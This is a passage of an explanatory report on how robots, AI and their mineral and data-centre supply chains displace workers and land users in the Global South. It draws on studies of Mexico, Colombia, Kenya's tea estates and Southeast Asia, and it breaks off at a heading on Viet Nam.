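# How automation, AI and the hardware behind them displace poor and marginalised people in the Global South

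## What displacement means and how machines and hardware can cause it

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people would otherwise do. One form is the industrial robot, which companies can reprogram to weld, paint, assemble or pack. Artificial intelligence (AI) extends automation to work with words, images and decisions, including work in offices and call centres. Both robots and AI depend on motors, batteries and chips, the metals inside them, and data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. Through trade in these goods and services, decisions in rich countries affect people in the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific.

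Critics hold that large-scale automation and the expansion of its hardware displace marginalised people in the Global South. Marginalised people have weak legal, political or economic standing, and include landless farmers, Dalits (the people at the bottom of the South Asian caste order), Indigenous peoples, informal workers and many low-paid women. "Displace" covers both a machinist who loses her job to a robot and a family that leaves its house because a mining company has acquired the land under it, and these two kinds of displacement need separate evidence.

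### Four kinds of loss

The simplest form of displacement is job displacement, which means losing a job or earnings because a machine or program does the work. The machine or program may belong to a competitor, so it can be on a different continent from the worker.

Displacement is harder to detect when a job is never created than when a worker is laid off. Suppose a clothing company that would have opened a plant in Ethiopia buys robots and keeps sewing in Germany. Nobody in Ethiopia loses a job, and no statistical office records a loss. Researchers can only compare what happened with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, so their results depend heavily on that estimate. For countries that hope to grow through factory exports, these missing jobs could still be a bigger loss than layoffs.

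The other two kinds concern land and livelihoods. The World Bank's *ESS5* (2018), a guidance note on land acquisition and resettlement in projects the Bank finances, defines physical displacement as relocation, loss of residential land or loss of shelter. It defines economic displacement as the loss of land, assets or access to assets that deprives people of their income or other means of living. Those means include foraging, fishing and petty trade as well as wages, so a herder who keeps her house but loses her pasture to a mine's safety zone is economically displaced. The standard also protects people who occupy land without legal title, if they were there before a cut-off date, and people whose land a project makes unusable without formally taking it.

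The Bank's definition of displacement leaves a gap. If a dam changes a river's flow and a farmer's yields fall downstream, but the project has put no restriction on her land, the Bank deals with her case under a separate standard. She has still lost part of her livelihood in the ordinary sense. Mines and data centres can also compete with farmers for water.

### Two routes from cause to loss

One way machines can displace people is by reducing the demand for labour. When a robot or AI service becomes cheaper than the people who do a task, a firm that buys it needs fewer workers for each unit of output. The firm's costs fall, so it cuts its prices and sells more, perhaps taking sales from a firm elsewhere that still does the task by hand. Where wages are low enough, firms have no financial reason to make the switch because the machine costs more than the labour it saves.

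Computing hardware can also displace people through its demand for land and minerals. More computing requires more chips, batteries, cables and buildings. These require lithium, cobalt, nickel and copper, and sites with power and water. A company obtains a concession, or a government acquires the land, and the people who live there leave or lose their fields. This can happen whether or not AI does anyone's job well. It is hard to attribute this displacement to AI, since the same cobalt goes into cars and phones. A village displaced by a mine may have lost its land to supply several industries, of which AI is a small one.

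### The task model

Many economists analyse the labour route by treating production as a set of tasks. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017) applies this approach to American local labour markets. In its model, each industry combines its tasks in fixed proportions, so more of one cannot make up for less of another. People can do every task, but robots can do only those below a technical threshold. Progress in robotics raises the threshold, and firms then use robots for every task below it, because the model assumes robots are cheaper than workers for those tasks. The important quantity is the proportional saving, which is 30% if a robot does for $7 what costs $10 in wages.

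When the threshold moves, it affects employment in two ways. The displacement effect is the fall in labour needed to make a given amount of output. The productivity effect is the extra demand for workers that arises because costs have fallen. The industry can sell more at a lower price, and other industries also hire as total output grows. Only the productivity effect depends on the size of the saving, so a machine that is barely cheaper than a worker removes as much work as a far cheaper one but creates much less new demand for workers. This is a particular problem for low-wage countries, where the saving is small. Low wages protect jobs as long as firms hold off automating, but the firms that do automate at a thin margin create little new demand to offset the loss.

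A stripped-down example makes the balance visible. Suppose labour is a factory's only cost at the start. The factory automates a share *s* of its tasks, at a proportional saving *c* on each. It now needs *s* fewer workers per unit, and its unit cost falls by *s* × *c*. Prices fall in step. Demand has elasticity *e*, meaning that a 1% price cut raises sales by *e*%. Sales therefore grow by about *e* × *s* × *c*, and employment changes by about

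*s*(*ec* − 1).

If *s* = 10% and *c* = 30%, the price falls by 3%. With *e* = 2, sales rise by 6%, which is too little to offset the 10% cut in workers per unit, and employment falls by about 4%. With *e* = 5, sales rise by 15% and employment grows by about 5%. The break-even elasticity is 1/*c*, here about 3.3. The share of tasks automated affects how much employment changes, but not whether it rises or falls.

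The formula is an approximation for small changes (an exact calculation with constant elasticity gives −4.3% and +4.8%). It also assumes that wages don't change and that the factory passes on the whole saving. If the owners keep the saving as profit, sales don't grow and the full 10% of jobs are lost. Of the assumptions, treating labour as the only cost favours job growth the most. In a factory where wages are a fifth of costs and materials the rest, the same automation lowers the price by only 0.6%, and the break-even elasticity rises to about 17.

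### Why the automating factory can hire while its rival dismisses

An elasticity of 5 sounds implausible for total sales of a product such as shirts, because people won't buy 15% more shirts when shirts get 3% cheaper. But they may well switch from one factory's shirts to another's. Acemoglu and Restrepo give these two responses separate elasticities, with a higher one for switching between places.

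Their equation can also be applied to two equally large producers when only the first automates, with the same 10% and 30% as before. In this example, the elasticity is 5 for switching between the producers and 2 for the product as a whole, and total income and wages are fixed. The first producer's price falls by 3%, so the average price of the product falls by 1.5%. The first producer loses 10% of its jobs to displacement and gains 15% from its lower price, but loses another 4.5% because the average price it competes against has also fallen. Its employment therefore rises by 0.5%. The second producer, which doesn't automate, loses 4.5% of its jobs. Together they employ 2% fewer people. In the original model, the two places are American commuting zones, so workers can move between them, but workers usually can't follow a job across a national border.

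*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found the same pattern within France, comparing 55,390 manufacturing firms between 2010 and 2015. The 598 firms that bought robots accounted for about a fifth of the employment. Hours worked grew 10.9% more in these firms than in similar firms without robots. A rise of 10 percentage points in adoption among a firm's competitors went with a 2.5% fall in its own employment. Overall, the average level of adoption, 20 percentage points, was associated with a 3.2% decline in industry employment, as a 3.9% loss among competitors outweighed a 0.7% gain from the adopters' hiring.

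That total is less certain than the pattern behind it. It shrinks to about 1.2% with broader industry controls, and the firms that buy robots may be ones that would have grown anyway. The total also leaves out any jobs that cheaper goods create in other industries, and it leaves out foreign competitors because every firm in the data was French.

Acemoglu and colleagues also worked out how large the saving must be for an adopter to gain workers relative to its rivals while the industry loses them. For firms with hardly any automation to begin with, the range runs from 1/(*f* − 1) to 1/(1 + *m*), where *f* is the elasticity of switching between firms and *m* measures how readily the supply of machines responds to price. With *f* = 5 and *m* = 1, the range is 25% to 50%, which includes a saving of 30%. With a smaller saving, the adopter shrinks relative to its rivals, and with a larger one,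 costs fall so far that total employment rises. There is no such range if customers hardly ever switch between firms.

### Gross losses, net losses and exposure

A gross count of displacement includes everyone who loses a job, while a net count subtracts the jobs that other people gain. The World Bank's *Future Jobs* (2025) estimates that robot adoption in five Southeast Asian countries helped create jobs for 2 million skilled formal workers and displaced 1.4 million low-skilled workers between 2018 and 2022. That is a net gain of 600,000 jobs, but the gross figure of 1.4 million matters more for a claim about poor people, because the new jobs went mostly to others.

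Estimates of job losses also depend on which effects are counted. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot reduced employment by 6.2 jobs in an American commuting zone considered in isolation. The estimate fell to 5.6 when they included the jobs that cheaper goods create elsewhere, and to about 3 when they counted only the declines in the industries most exposed to robots.

In poorer countries a lost job may not appear as unemployment, since few people can afford to go without work. They move into informal work, without a registered contract, labour protection or social insurance. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) simulates a 1% fall in the price of AI in a Latin American economy where about half of workers are informal and firms import their AI. When AI substitutes for formal workers, demand for them weakens and the informal sector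 absorbs more people, but when AI complements them by making them more productive, formal employment expands. The result depends on an assumed elasticity. Workers in the simulation also earn the same wage in either sector, so the model cannot show how much a person loses by moving.

Exposure is the share of tasks or jobs that a technology could change. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite an estimate by Frey and Osborne that 47% of American workers were at risk of automation within two decades. They also cite a later estimate by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, who put the figure for rich countries at 9% of jobs after accounting for the different tasks that people in the same occupation do. Even a correct figure would be a poor guide to job losses, because firms may find the machine too expensive, wages may adjust, and other industries may hire. The same caution applies to the estimate in the World Bank's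 *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs at risk in low- and middle-income countries, against 14.2% in high-income ones.

Exposure can also understate the damage. A sewing job in Dhaka that no local employer would automate has almost no exposure in practice, but it can still disappear because of a robot in another country. Exposure also leaves out jobs that are never created.

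### Extraction or growth

Writers on AI colonialism treat displacement through labour and displacement through land as parts of one system. Regilme, in *Artificial intelligence colonialism*, argues that AI concentrates wealth in an elite mostly in the Global North, while workers in the Global South do insecure, badly paid work for it and mines and data centres damage the ecosystems around them. Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, argue on philosophical grounds that AI's supply chain makes it harder for people in poorer countries to reach the minimum that a dignified life requires. They accept that resource extraction is not unique to AI and place it in an older, unjust world order. They cite an estimate by Hickel and colleagues that poorer countries lost $242 trillion through the appropriation of resources and labour between 1990 and 2015. That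 figure covers the whole global economy and stops before the present AI boom, so it doesn't measure what AI has added.

In *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, Tubaro (2025) traces both minerals and data work (labelling, transcribing and checking the material that AI systems learn from) from Argentina and Madagascar to the countries that use them. Argentina supplies lithium and data work to the United States. Madagascar sends nickel and cobalt from the Ambatovy mine largely to Japan and South Korea, and data work to France.

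She mainly argues that others pay part of the AI companies' costs. Argentine data workers tend to be educated men who can accept low-paid, unprotected work because another job provides their social insurance. In Madagascar, nine in ten data workers are under 35 and three quarters have degrees, yet many live with their parents because the pay is low for the capital. Mining produced 32.2% of Madagascar's exports in 2021 but only 1.07% of government revenue. Argentina had 28 social conflicts around mining in 2022.

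Tubaro also acknowledges the benefits, including mining infrastructure and access to dollars, and she considers "extraction" too loose a metaphor for measuring anything. She prefers "footprint", which ties each harm to a place. Her analysis is mainly conceptual. She draws on other people's data for two sets of countries and doesn't estimate how much of the lithium or nickel goes to AI. She cites a calculation by Berthelot and colleagues that a year of one generative AI service uses minerals and metals equivalent to those in 5,659 smartphones. AI use has grown a great deal since that 2024 paper, but the footprint it started from was small.

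Some of the study's cases also fit displacement better than others. Its data workers are underpaid urban graduates, and low pay is a real grievance but not the same as losing a job or a home. The people living near Ambatovy fit better, but the study gives the least detail about them.

Economists who stress growth begin with the productivity effect. In East Asia, according to the World Bank, gains in productivity and scale have so far outweighed the jobs lost to new technologies. The Bank's *World Development Report 2026* argues that poorer countries can benefit from AI without building the largest models, provided they adapt it to local languages, institutions and needs. It also projects that AI could let them achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. This is the Bank's most ambitious claim, and it depends on governments acting quickly on electricity, connectivity, skills and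 institutions, which is far from certain.

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare. The growth economists compare a country with the technology to the same country without it and add up the gains and losses. Writers on extraction ask who keeps the value and who bears the losses, and they seldom estimate what the miners or data workers would have earned otherwise. A mine can raise national income while leaving nearby families poorer.

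Economic growth from AI may come too late to help the people most at risk, especially those without savings or unemployment insurance. A background study for the World Bank's 2026 report, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn described it, warned that in developing economies disruption may come sooner than productivity gains. Workers whose jobs AI could automate are often already online, while workers it could help often lack a reliable internet connection. In poorer countries, the jobs that could be automated are often among the better, formal ones.

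## Robots in rich countries and export jobs in poorer ones

The United States has 295 industrial robots per 10,000 workers and Mexico has about 59, according to *The Political Economy of Automation and Fragmented Production* (Boix, González-Rostani and Owen, 2025). Mexico sends more than 80% of its exports to the United States, so a Mexican machine operator competes with American robots as well as American workers. This is why much of the best evidence on the effects of foreign robots comes from Mexico.

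That evidence concerns conventional robots. Most studies rely on robot counts from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body that surveys suppliers, and these counts leave out software and AI. A review, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), notes that there is still little evidence on general-purpose humanoid robots. The estimates below therefore describe losses to robots and don't measure what AI has added.

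### From a robot in Ohio to a lost job in Mexico

Suppose a company in Ohio needs steel brackets for its washing machines. A bracket costs $10 to make by hand in Ohio, or $8 to make in a Mexican town and truck north, so the company imports them. The company then installs robots that cut the cost of making a bracket in Ohio by 30%, to $7. It orders fewer brackets from Mexico, or none. The Mexican factory dismisses workers or stops replacing those who leave, and the shops where the workers spent their wages lose customers.

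With a saving of only 15%, the bracket would still cost $8.50 in Ohio and the company would keep importing. The town's jobs are safe until robots can make the same goods for less than the delivered price, and then many may be lost at once. Boix and colleagues report that the average price of a robot fell by about 80% between 1995 and 2017, from more than $130,000 to under $27,000.

*Robots and Reshoring* (Faber, 2020), a study of Mexican labour markets, gives several reasons why the company might put its robots in the United States rather than Mexico. Installing a robot and fitting it into a production line costs another 40–150% of its purchase price, and the specialists who do this work are easier to find in the United States. Producing at home also reduces transport costs and keeps the factory close to its customers.

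Automation in Ohio can also create jobs in Mexico. Lower costs let the Ohio company cut its prices and sell more washing machines, and each machine still needs wiring that people in a second Mexican town assemble by hand. If sales rise by 10%, so do orders for wiring, and factories in the second town hire more workers. This is the productivity effect of the task model, working across a border. Mexican factories may also gain from cheaper American parts and materials.

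Which force is stronger depends on what a country exports and to whom. *Robots, Tasks and Trade* (Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers, 2018), a World Bank study across countries and industries, found that robots in richer countries raised those countries' imports from less developed countries in the same industry, and raised their exports to them even more. The study's simulations suggest that wages in the South may eventually rise. But Faber points out that the increase in imports disappears when the same researchers look at the United States alone, so countries that depend on the American market may not benefit.

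### Measuring a town's exposure to foreign robots

Nobody records which American robot competes with which Mexican town. Faber therefore assigns robots to towns according to what each town exported before robots became common. He calls the result exposure to foreign robots. Unlike the exposure figures for AI, which count tasks or jobs that a technology could change, it is a number of robots per thousand local workers:

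exposure = sum over industries of ℓ × (*R*₁ − *R*₀) × *O* ÷ *L*

For each industry, ℓ is the share of all the town's workers who made that industry's exports in 1990. *R*₀ and *R*₁ are the numbers of robots in the same US industry at the start and end of the period. *O* is US imports from Mexico divided by the US industry's output in 1992, and it scales the robots down to those that plausibly compete with Mexican labour. *L* is the number of workers, in thousands, who made the industry's exports across Mexico in 1990.

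A hypothetical town has 100,000 workers, of whom 10,000 make car parts for export and 20,000 make clothes for export. The robot numbers cover ten years.

| | Car parts | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the town's workers (ℓ) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Robots added in the US industry (*R*₁ − *R*₀) | 50,000 | 100 |
| Imports from Mexico as a share of US output (*O*) | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Export workers across Mexico, in thousands (*L*) | 100 | 200 |
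| Exposure | 1.0 | 0.005 |

In car parts, 2% of the 50,000 new robots, or 1,000, compete with Mexico. The town has a tenth of Mexico's export workers in the industry, so the formula assigns it 100 of those robots, or one per thousand of its workers. Clothing employs twice as many people in the town as car parts but adds almost nothing, because American clothing makers bought so few robots. The town's total is 1.005 robots per thousand workers.

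Faber estimates that one unit of exposure lowers growth in the share of working-age people with a job by 0.58 percentage points a decade. A town with 200,000 people of working age and one unit of exposure would end the decade with about 1,200 fewer jobs than an otherwise identical town with no exposure.

The clothing column also shows the limits of this research. A measure that mostly reflects cars and electronics provides little evidence about the women who sew for export in Dhaka or Phnom Penh, because their competitors abroad have hardly automated yet.

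Some of the data in Faber's formula are approximations. He measured export employment by employment in maquiladoras, the export factories that Mexico exempts from tariffs on imported parts, but these accounted for only about half of Mexico's exports in 2005. The International Federation of Robotics did not break down its US robot counts by industry until 2004, so he applied the later breakdown to earlier years.

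### Why the studies use robots in Europe

A simple comparison of exposed and unexposed towns could mislead. If car towns in Mexico run short of workers and can't expand, American carmakers may buy robots in response. Those towns would then have high exposure and slow job growth, but the slow growth would have caused the robot purchases.

Economists address this with an instrument, a variable that affects the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through it. Robot adoption in third countries can serve as one. German and Swedish carmakers buy robots partly for the same reason as American ones, because robots have become better and cheaper, but they have little reason to respond to a labour shortage in Ciudad Juárez. Researchers predict American adoption in each industry from European adoption, then use only the predicted part to explain what happened in Mexico. Faber used nine European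 countries and also replaced *O* with a general measure of how much each US industry buys from abroad.

The method fails if European robots affect Mexico by another route, for instance by replacing Mexican goods in Europe. That effect is small because Mexico sells little there. A bigger worry is that something other than robots changed an industry worldwide, such as car production, because the instrument would pick that up too. Faber repeated his analysis leaving out one industry's robots at a time, and still found an effect of foreign robots each time. He also found no sign that exposed places were already losing employment between 1970 and 1990.

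### Faber's estimate for Mexico

Faber used census data for 1,805 commuting zones, which are groups of municipalities that share a labour market. He compared changes in private employment between 1990 and 2000 and between 2000 and 2015. He accounted for schooling, the local mix of industries, tariff cuts under the North American Free Trade Agreement, competition from China and the spread of computers.

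A zone with average exposure ended the 25 years with an employment-to-population ratio 0.43 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. Across Mexico, that meant about 270,000 fewer jobs, a little over 1% of the kind of employment he counted. He found no effect before 2000, when there were still few robots. He estimates that about 5% of US robots compete with Mexican workers, and that each robot installed in the United States reduces Mexican employment by slightly more than one job.

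Allowing for statistical error, his main estimate ranges from roughly 140,000 to 400,000 jobs. The total leaves out any jobs that cheaper goods created elsewhere in Mexico. Only 251 of the 1,805 zones had any exposure, so the losses were concentrated there.

Machine operators in manufacturing lost the most jobs, especially those with only a primary education, and men lost more than women. Faber's figures imply about 470,000 fewer jobs for machine operators. Some of these people moved into craft work, shops and casual labouring, so the net loss is smaller. Faber doesn't show what the new jobs paid.

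Exposure reduced exports as well as employment, as expected if trade is the link. Between 2004 and 2014, a zone with average exposure exported about $1,600 less per worker than it would have without that exposure, cutting its export growth by about a fifth. The number of exporting plants also fell in more exposed zones relative to less exposed ones. Faber can't tell whether production moved back to the United States or new production never came to Mexico, but the result for workers is much the same either way.

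### Why another study of Mexico found no overall job loss

In *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019) used tax records of exports from each Mexican municipality between 2004 and 2014. They grouped the municipalities into 1,534 local labour markets and used robot adoption in Europe as an instrument for robot adoption in the United States. One more robot per thousand US workers cut growth in exports to the United States per Mexican worker by 6.7%, but they found no significant effect on wage employment, either in total or in manufacturing as a whole.

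Exposure actually rose by only about half a robot per thousand workers, so the 6.7% figure implies a loss of about 3.3%. Over the same decade, exports per worker in the average area grew by 110 log points (roughly a tripling). A loss that small might not show up in employment. Artuc and colleagues calculate that they would need about 1,000 more local labour markets to detect a job effect as small as the one they found for robots inside Mexico, so their result does not rule out a modest loss of jobs.

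The two studies also measure exposure differently, which probably explains much of their disagreement. Faber weights each industry by its export workers as a share of everyone who works in the town. Artuc and colleagues weight it by its share of the town's exports. A second town of 100,000 workers might have only 300 export workers, 100 making car parts and 200 making clothes. If exports per worker are the same in both towns, Artuc and colleagues give the second town the same exposure as the first, while Faber gives it a hundredth as much. American robots could eliminate the second town's exports and barely change its employment. When a sample includes many such places, the link between Artuc and colleagues' measure and jobs looks weak even if towns with many export workers have lost a lot of work.

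Artuc and colleagues control for how much each area exports, but they don't scale exposure by it. They take their export weights from 2004, when American robots may already have changed what Mexican towns sold, whereas Faber's weights date from 1990. Faber's measure is better for studying jobs, while theirs is suited to studying exports.

Factory jobs were lost in places where robots could do more of the work. In an area with twice the average share of replaceable jobs, one more US robot per thousand workers lowered manufacturing employment by 0.31% of the population, compared with 0.11% in an average area. The estimates imply that areas where fewer than about a fifth of jobs are replaceable gained factory work. Even in the areas with the most replaceable jobs, total wage employment didn't fall significantly. Either displaced factory workers found other paid work or the losses were too small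 to detect.

Both studies support the claim that robots in the United States reduced Mexican exports and led to factory job losses in vulnerable places. The national total of 270,000 lost jobs is much less certain, because it depends on one way of measuring exposure to those robots.

### Crime and votes in exposed towns

Boix and colleagues used Faber's exposure data to study crime and voting in the same places. They argue that when legal work disappears where criminal groups are strong, some people take illegal work instead. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with 0.25 more homicides per 10,000 people in 2018. Drug-related crime was also higher, but property crime was not. In the 2024 presidential election, one more foreign robot per thousand workers was associated with a vote share about 0.8 percentage points higher for Claudia Sheinbaum, the candidate of the left-populist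 party Morena.

The findings on crime deserve some caution because they may partly reflect the effect of living near the US border. The most exposed cities include Ciudad Juárez, Tijuana and Reynosa, which lie on the border and on major drug routes. The main analysis compares levels of crime after the robots arrived and controls for only eight broad regions. However, a separate index of organised crime, based on news reports, increased between 2000 and 2018 in more exposed places. Because the study reuses Faber's measure, it can't independently confirm the job losses he found.

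### Colombia

The effect of foreign robots is easier to separate from that of domestic robots in Colombia, which had only 124 industrial robots in 2016. The United States bought more than 30% of Colombia's exports.

*U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics* (Kugler, Kugler and colleagues, 2020) uses social security records that link workers to their employers and cover about 9 million formal workers per quarter from 2011 to 2016. The study measures exposure by multiplying an industry's share of local employment in 2008 by the number of robots per thousand workers in the same US industry. It uses robots in five European countries as the instrument.

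In the main estimates, each additional US robot eliminated 1.2 to 1.4 formal jobs in Colombia. The estimate using the European instrument was slightly below one job per robot. American companies added about 70,000 robots over the period, so Kugler and colleagues put the total loss at 63,000 to 100,000 jobs. Dismissals rose in exposed industries and wages fell. The effects were larger in places that had exported more to the United States, which again suggests that they came through trade.

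Older workers and people in firms with fewer than 250 employees lost the most. Women were no more likely than men to lose a job, but their wages fell further, and hiring fell only for women. The car, electronics and food industries did worst, while textiles showed no distinct effect.

These are losses of formal jobs. Someone who disappears from the social security records may be unemployed, out of the labour force or working informally, such as by selling food on the street. Kugler and colleagues found smaller effects where informal work was more common. They suggest that informal jobs cushion the shock, or that cheap informal suppliers help formal firms compete. Under either explanation, workers who lost formal jobs may still have lost income or insurance.

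The results differed when some of the same researchers followed individuals for longer. In *US Robots and their Impacts in Developing Countries* (Kugler, Kugler and Rodrigo, 2025), a set of conference slides, they tracked 2.9 million workers, classified by the industry that employed them in 2009. By 2016, workers from a highly exposed industry had earned 1.4% less in total than those from an industry with little exposure, though the number of years in which they had any earnings didn't fall. People who changed firms within their industry avoided losses, while those who switched industries or moved elsewhere tended to lose the most.

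Unlike the earlier estimates, the new ones show larger losses for high earners and people in big firms, though older workers still do badly. This weakens the claim that American robots mainly hurt Colombia's most vulnerable formal workers. It also makes the estimate of 63,000 to 100,000 lost jobs seem less reliable, and the evidence is now stronger for lower pay than for lost jobs.

The trade explanation also has a problem, because in the 2025 results robots reduced Colombia's exports to the United States mainly in the primary sector. Companies can move factories to the United States but not mines or plantations, so reshoring is unlikely to be the main reason for the fall.

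### Other exporters and foreign investment

Evidence from Brazil and China is consistent with the Mexican studies. Stemmler's work on Brazil, cited by Faber, found that foreign robots reduced manufacturing employment by cutting exports of finished goods. Later work by Stemmler, cited by Boix and colleagues, found that foreign automation raised demand for raw materials such as mining products. A country can therefore keep its export earnings while factory workers lose jobs and mining expands.

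*Global Production Automation and China's Export Adjustment* (2026) used Chinese customs data by city and industry from 2010 to 2016. It found that robots in developed market economies lowered Chinese exports, especially where trade costs were low. Robots in countries that compete with China from a similar starting point had no significant effect.

In a working paper for the International Labour Organization, Carbonero, Ernst and Weber (2018) estimate that robots at home and abroad reduced employment in emerging economies by 11% between 2005 and 2014. Even with domestic robots included, this figure is hard to believe, because it is about nine times the proportional loss that Faber found from foreign robots in Mexico, and most emerging economies had very few robots at the time.

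The strongest recent evidence against the idea that robots lead companies to bring production home comes from *Are Robots Shifting Foreign Direct Investments?* (De Nicola, Tan and Tang, 2026), which examined new projects that companies from 65 countries opened abroad between 2003 and 2021. When an industry added 1% more robots at home, its investment abroad rose by up to 0.8%. About 70% of the increase came from companies opening more projects, and jobs per project didn't fall. Most of the effect came from manufacturing plants opened to produce more efficiently, the kind that reshoring should threaten.

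The size of that effect is uncertain. The 0.8% comes from an instrumental-variable estimate, while simpler methods give 0.06% to 0.1%. The data also cover only new projects and expansions, not closures or orders to independent suppliers. If a US company opened a plant in Vietnam and stopped buying brackets from a Mexican firm in the same year, the data would include only the new plant.

Whether a firm automates before or after it starts producing or buying abroad may explain some of the conflict. Boix and colleagues describe a study of Spanish firms by Stapleton and Webb. Firms that were already producing or buying abroad when they automated later got a smaller share of their imports from lower-wage countries. Firms that automated first became more likely to start importing from those countries, perhaps because they had grown enough to afford it. On this evidence, places that already have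 export factories have the most to lose from robots abroad, while places new to exporting might gain.

### How common reshoring is

Some companies bring production home, but usually on a small scale. Artuc and colleagues cite a survey in which about 4% of manufacturers in selected European countries had moved some activity back between 2010 and 2012. New moves abroad were considerably more common. In other surveys, about 15% of firms in Britain and 20% of large US companies were involved in reshoring. Firms often say they moved production back because of poor quality or logistics costs, which have little to do with robots.

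De Backer and colleagues found that industries with more robots moved less new work abroad between 2010 and 2014, but they found no sign that robots led multinational companies to bring existing jobs and equipment home. People often call both changes reshoring. Krenz and colleagues did find a link, with one more robot per thousand workers raising their measure of reshoring by 3.5%. Their measure covers whole industries, so it can't show that a particular plant moved because of robots.

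The Reshoring Initiative, an organisation that helps US companies return production home, has recorded more than 200 cases since the mid-2010s, according to Boix and colleagues. Companies often named automation as a reason. In one case, the packaging company Group Phoenix spent $48.7 million expanding a plant in Virginia in 2016 and moved 145 jobs there from Colombia. If all 200 cases were that size, they would account for about 29,000 jobs worldwide. If the larger estimates are right, most of the damage in exporting countries must come from smaller orders and from factories that companies never build there.

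Even the successful cases seldom isolate the effect of robots. Group Phoenix makes plastic packaging, an industry that uses many robots, but Virginia's governor credited the state's manufacturing hub for the company's move. Caterpillar brought work back from China because of 3D printing, not robots. It adopted the technology in 2012 and cut production costs by 90%. The heating and cooling company Carrier planned to move an Indianapolis plant to Mexico but kept it in Indianapolis because of subsidies, then spent money on automating it. No Mexican workers were dismissed, but Mexico didn't get the jobs it had expected.

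The best-known attempt to bring shoe production back to rich countries failed. Adidas opened two highly automated "Speedfactories", in Ansbach in Germany and in Atlanta, to make 500,000 pairs of shoes a year. They employed about 160 people, while a typical factory in Asia employed more than 1,000. In November 2019, Adidas announced that it would close both plants by April 2020 and use their technology at two of its suppliers in Asia. Faber still used the plants as an example of reshoring in his study published in 2020.

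## Machines in the factories and fields of poorer countries

Workers in poorer countries can lose their jobs to machines their own employers buy, as well as to robots abroad. When Adidas closed its Speedfactories, for example, it planned to use their technology at suppliers in Asia. Low wages delay such purchases but don't prevent them. Tea estates in Kenya have bought harvesters that replace pickers earning about $150 a month. Most of these machines, like the robots abroad, are conventional, so AI accounts for few of the job losses.

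### When a machine costs less than the workers it replaces

A firm gains from a machine if its yearly cost is lower than the wages it saves in a year. The yearly cost includes fuel, repairs and the operators' pay. It also includes the purchase price, spread over the machine's life with interest:

*P* × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

Here *P* is the price, *r* the interest rate and *n* the number of years the machine lasts.

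Kenya's tea-harvesting machines are a good example because their price is on record. In May 2023, protesters destroyed nine machines belonging to Ekaterra, the maker of Lipton tea. The Kenya Tea Growers Association put the damage at $1.2 million, according to Semafor's *Kenya's tea pickers are destroying the machines replacing them* (2023), or about $133,000 each. The Fuller Project's *Women workers at high risk from automation* reported that one machine could replace more than 100 workers, and quoted a picker who had earned $150 a month before machines took over part of her work. The table assumes that a harvester lasts eight years, the estate borrows at 12%, fuel and repairs cost 15% of the price each year, and five people operate the machine.

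| | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Purchase price, spread over eight years | 27,000 |
| Fuel and repairs | 20,000 |
| Five operators at $150 a month | 9,000 |
| Total cost of the machine | 56,000 |
| Wages of 100 pickers at $150 a month | 180,000 |

On these figures the estate saves about $124,000 a year. Wages would have to fall to about $41 a month before picking by hand became cheaper. The saving depends mostly on how many pickers the machine replaces. Langat's *Schools shut, families displaced* gives a range of 20 to more than 100 per machine. A harvester at this price would lose money if it replaced 20 pickers and would break even at about 31.

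Smaller machines pick less tea and cost less. The Standard's *Man vs machine* reports that one at a James Finlay estate picks 400 kilograms a day. Hand pickers earn 13 to 17 shillings a kilogram, according to Ndung'u's *How East African tea-picking labour rescued Mt Kenya*. At those rates, the small machine saves around $40–50 a day in hand pickers' wages, before subtracting fuel and its operators' pay.

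Factory robots are harder to justify where wages are low. The World Bank estimates an average price of $21,407, in 2010 dollars, for the jointed-arm robots common in car plants. If installation doubles that, a robot costs about $8,000 a year over nine years at 12% interest, excluding power and repairs. To pay for itself, it must do a sixth of one person's job where a worker costs $50,000 a year, but replace nearly three people where a worker costs $3,000. Exporters may buy robots anyway, because foreign customers want uniform quality and quick delivery.

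The Bank also calculated the national income at which each type of robot becomes worthwhile, but the calculation appears to contain an error. The yearly cost per worker should be the robot's price divided by its lifetime and by the number of workers it replaces. The Bank multiplied by the lifetime instead, which gives $41,883 per worker for the car robot rather than about $520. Even $520 is too low, because it leaves out installation and interest and assumes that each robot replaces 4.6 people, a number based on estimates of total job losses in the United States. The Bank's data on actual purchases are more useful. In East Asia, robot use rises with wages. Indonesia and the Philippines have few robots, and a large share of those are used in rubber and plastics, where simple, cheap models are enough.

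### Robots in five Southeast Asian countries

The World Bank found that robots helped create 2 million jobs and displaced 1.4 million workers in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Viet Nam between 2018 and 2022. The new jobs were equal to 4.3% of skilled formal employment. The displaced workers, who did routine manual work such as assembly, were equal to 3.3% of low-skilled formal employment.

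The Bank's researchers estimated these job numbers by comparing jobs and wages in places more and less exposed to robots, then scaling the difference up by the number of robots each country had added. They measured each province's or district's exposure much as Kugler and colleagues did for Colombia, but with robots inside the country, and used average robot adoption in 54 countries as an instrument.

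Places more exposed to technology gained jobs overall, most clearly for people with higher education, but hourly wages there fell for people with no more than primary schooling. Poor workers therefore had little share in the gain, although the World Bank (2025) could fairly report in a press release that technology had boosted employment so far.

The totals are less certain than the direction of the effects. The study's overview gives 2 million new jobs, while a later chapter gives 1.67 million for workers with higher education. The percentages also imply about 42 million low-skilled formal workers in the five countries but only 3.3 million in Viet Nam, which is implausibly few for a country of its size. The regional and Vietnamese estimates probably define these workers differently. The Bank warns that data coverage varies between countries and that unmeasured national changes could affect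 the results.

### Viet Nam

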